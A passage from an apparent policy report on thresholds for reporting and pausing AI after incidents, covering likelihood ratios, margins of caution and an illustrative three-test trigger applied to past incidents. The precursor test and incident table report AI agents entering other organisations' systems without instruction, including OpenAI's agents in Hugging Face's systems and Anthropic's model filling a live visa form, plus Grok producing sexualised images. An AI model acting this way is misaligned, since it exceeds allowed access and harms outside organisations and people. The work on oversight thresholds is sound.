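| 10 | 18.8 | 28% | Yes | Yes |

A sound model gets 5 or more complaints in 37% of months, so most of these reports would be false alarms. That is acceptable only if a report really is so small a burden. The same model gets 10 or more complaints in less than 1% of months.

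The rule also sets a lower threshold when the possible harm is more severe. If a missed pause led to a loss of 3,000 units instead of 300, the company should pause at 7 complaints.

A single strange event can justify a pause too. Suppose an agent does something that has a 1 in 10 chance of happening if the model is dangerous but only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 100, six times the ratio needed for a pause. When the evidence is this strong, rough estimates can be good enough. If the chance for a safe model were 1 in 200 instead, the ratio would be 20, which is still just enough for a pause.

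Choosing *F* and *M* is a political judgement. Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs in setting a threshold: how to balance false alarms against misses, how to weigh harms against benefits, and how much to consider the cost of precautions. They suggest a larger margin of safety for harm that is more serious and harder to reverse.

Raman and colleagues suggest another way to build in caution. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 11, and the threshold is 10. The best estimate is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it, so they would run a larger trial before concluding that the model is safe.

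### An illustrative trigger

The trigger below is only an illustration of how these ideas could fit together. An incident needs to meet just one of its three tests.

| Test | What meets it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute harm | An AI system materially contributes to at least 10 deaths or serious injuries, or $100 million in losses of any kind, adding together cases with the same cause over a year | Independent investigation |
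| Excess over baseline | A monthly count of one type of harm is more than three standard deviations above the regulator's published baseline, and at least 25% above it | The company must explain the rise within 30 days |
| Precursor | Theft of a frontier model's weights, an agent's uninstructed entry into another organisation's systems, or the failure of all but one of the safeguards against harm that would meet the first test | Report within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt |

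The threshold of 10 casualties comes from the number of investigations an agency could manage. In the earlier example of 1,000 incidents a year with a tail exponent of 1.5, about 32 would involve 10 or more casualties. An agency with staff for three investigations a year would need a threshold of about 50 casualties.

The excess test requires a rise of 25% because very large counts make trivial changes statistically significant. If a company normally flags a million conversations a month, three standard deviations is a rise of only 0.3%. Raman and colleagues make the same point about capabilities, arguing that an increase can be detectable without being intolerable. They would respond to a small increase with more testing.

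The excess test would still give occasional false alarms by chance. With 20 types of harm, each averaging 4 cases a month, there would be about two every three years.

The table applies the trigger to three incidents.

| Incident | Absolute harm | Excess over baseline | Precursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Not met, because a faulty update to ordinary security software caused it | Not met | Not met |
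| Grok's sexualised images, winter 2025–26 | Not met, unless the victims' distress counts as serious injury | Met, at about 6,700 images an hour against an average of 79 on the five other leading sites | Not met |
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | Not met, because nobody was hurt and the losses were limited | No useful baseline | Met |

The trigger excludes the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike outage, which had nothing to do with frontier AI, and includes two incidents that California's casualty and property thresholds would exclude. If an AI coding agent had written CrowdStrike's update and nobody had checked it, the outage would have met the absolute harm test, with losses 54 times the threshold. Like the hospital dosing error described earlier, it would probably still have fallen outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

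These incidents were already familiar when the trigger was drawn up, so they are an easy test of it. The excess test could have caught Grok's images only if a regulator had already been counting sexualised deepfakes. It is also much too weak for harms that are both common and severe. A 25% rise in suicides among ChatGPT users would mean 27,000 more deaths a year, so a regulator would need a far smaller margin for suicide, and far better data to apply it.

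Lawyers could also argue over the precursor test. Anthropic's model filled in a live visa form that was open to anyone, so a company could reasonably deny that using it was "entry" into the State Department's systems.
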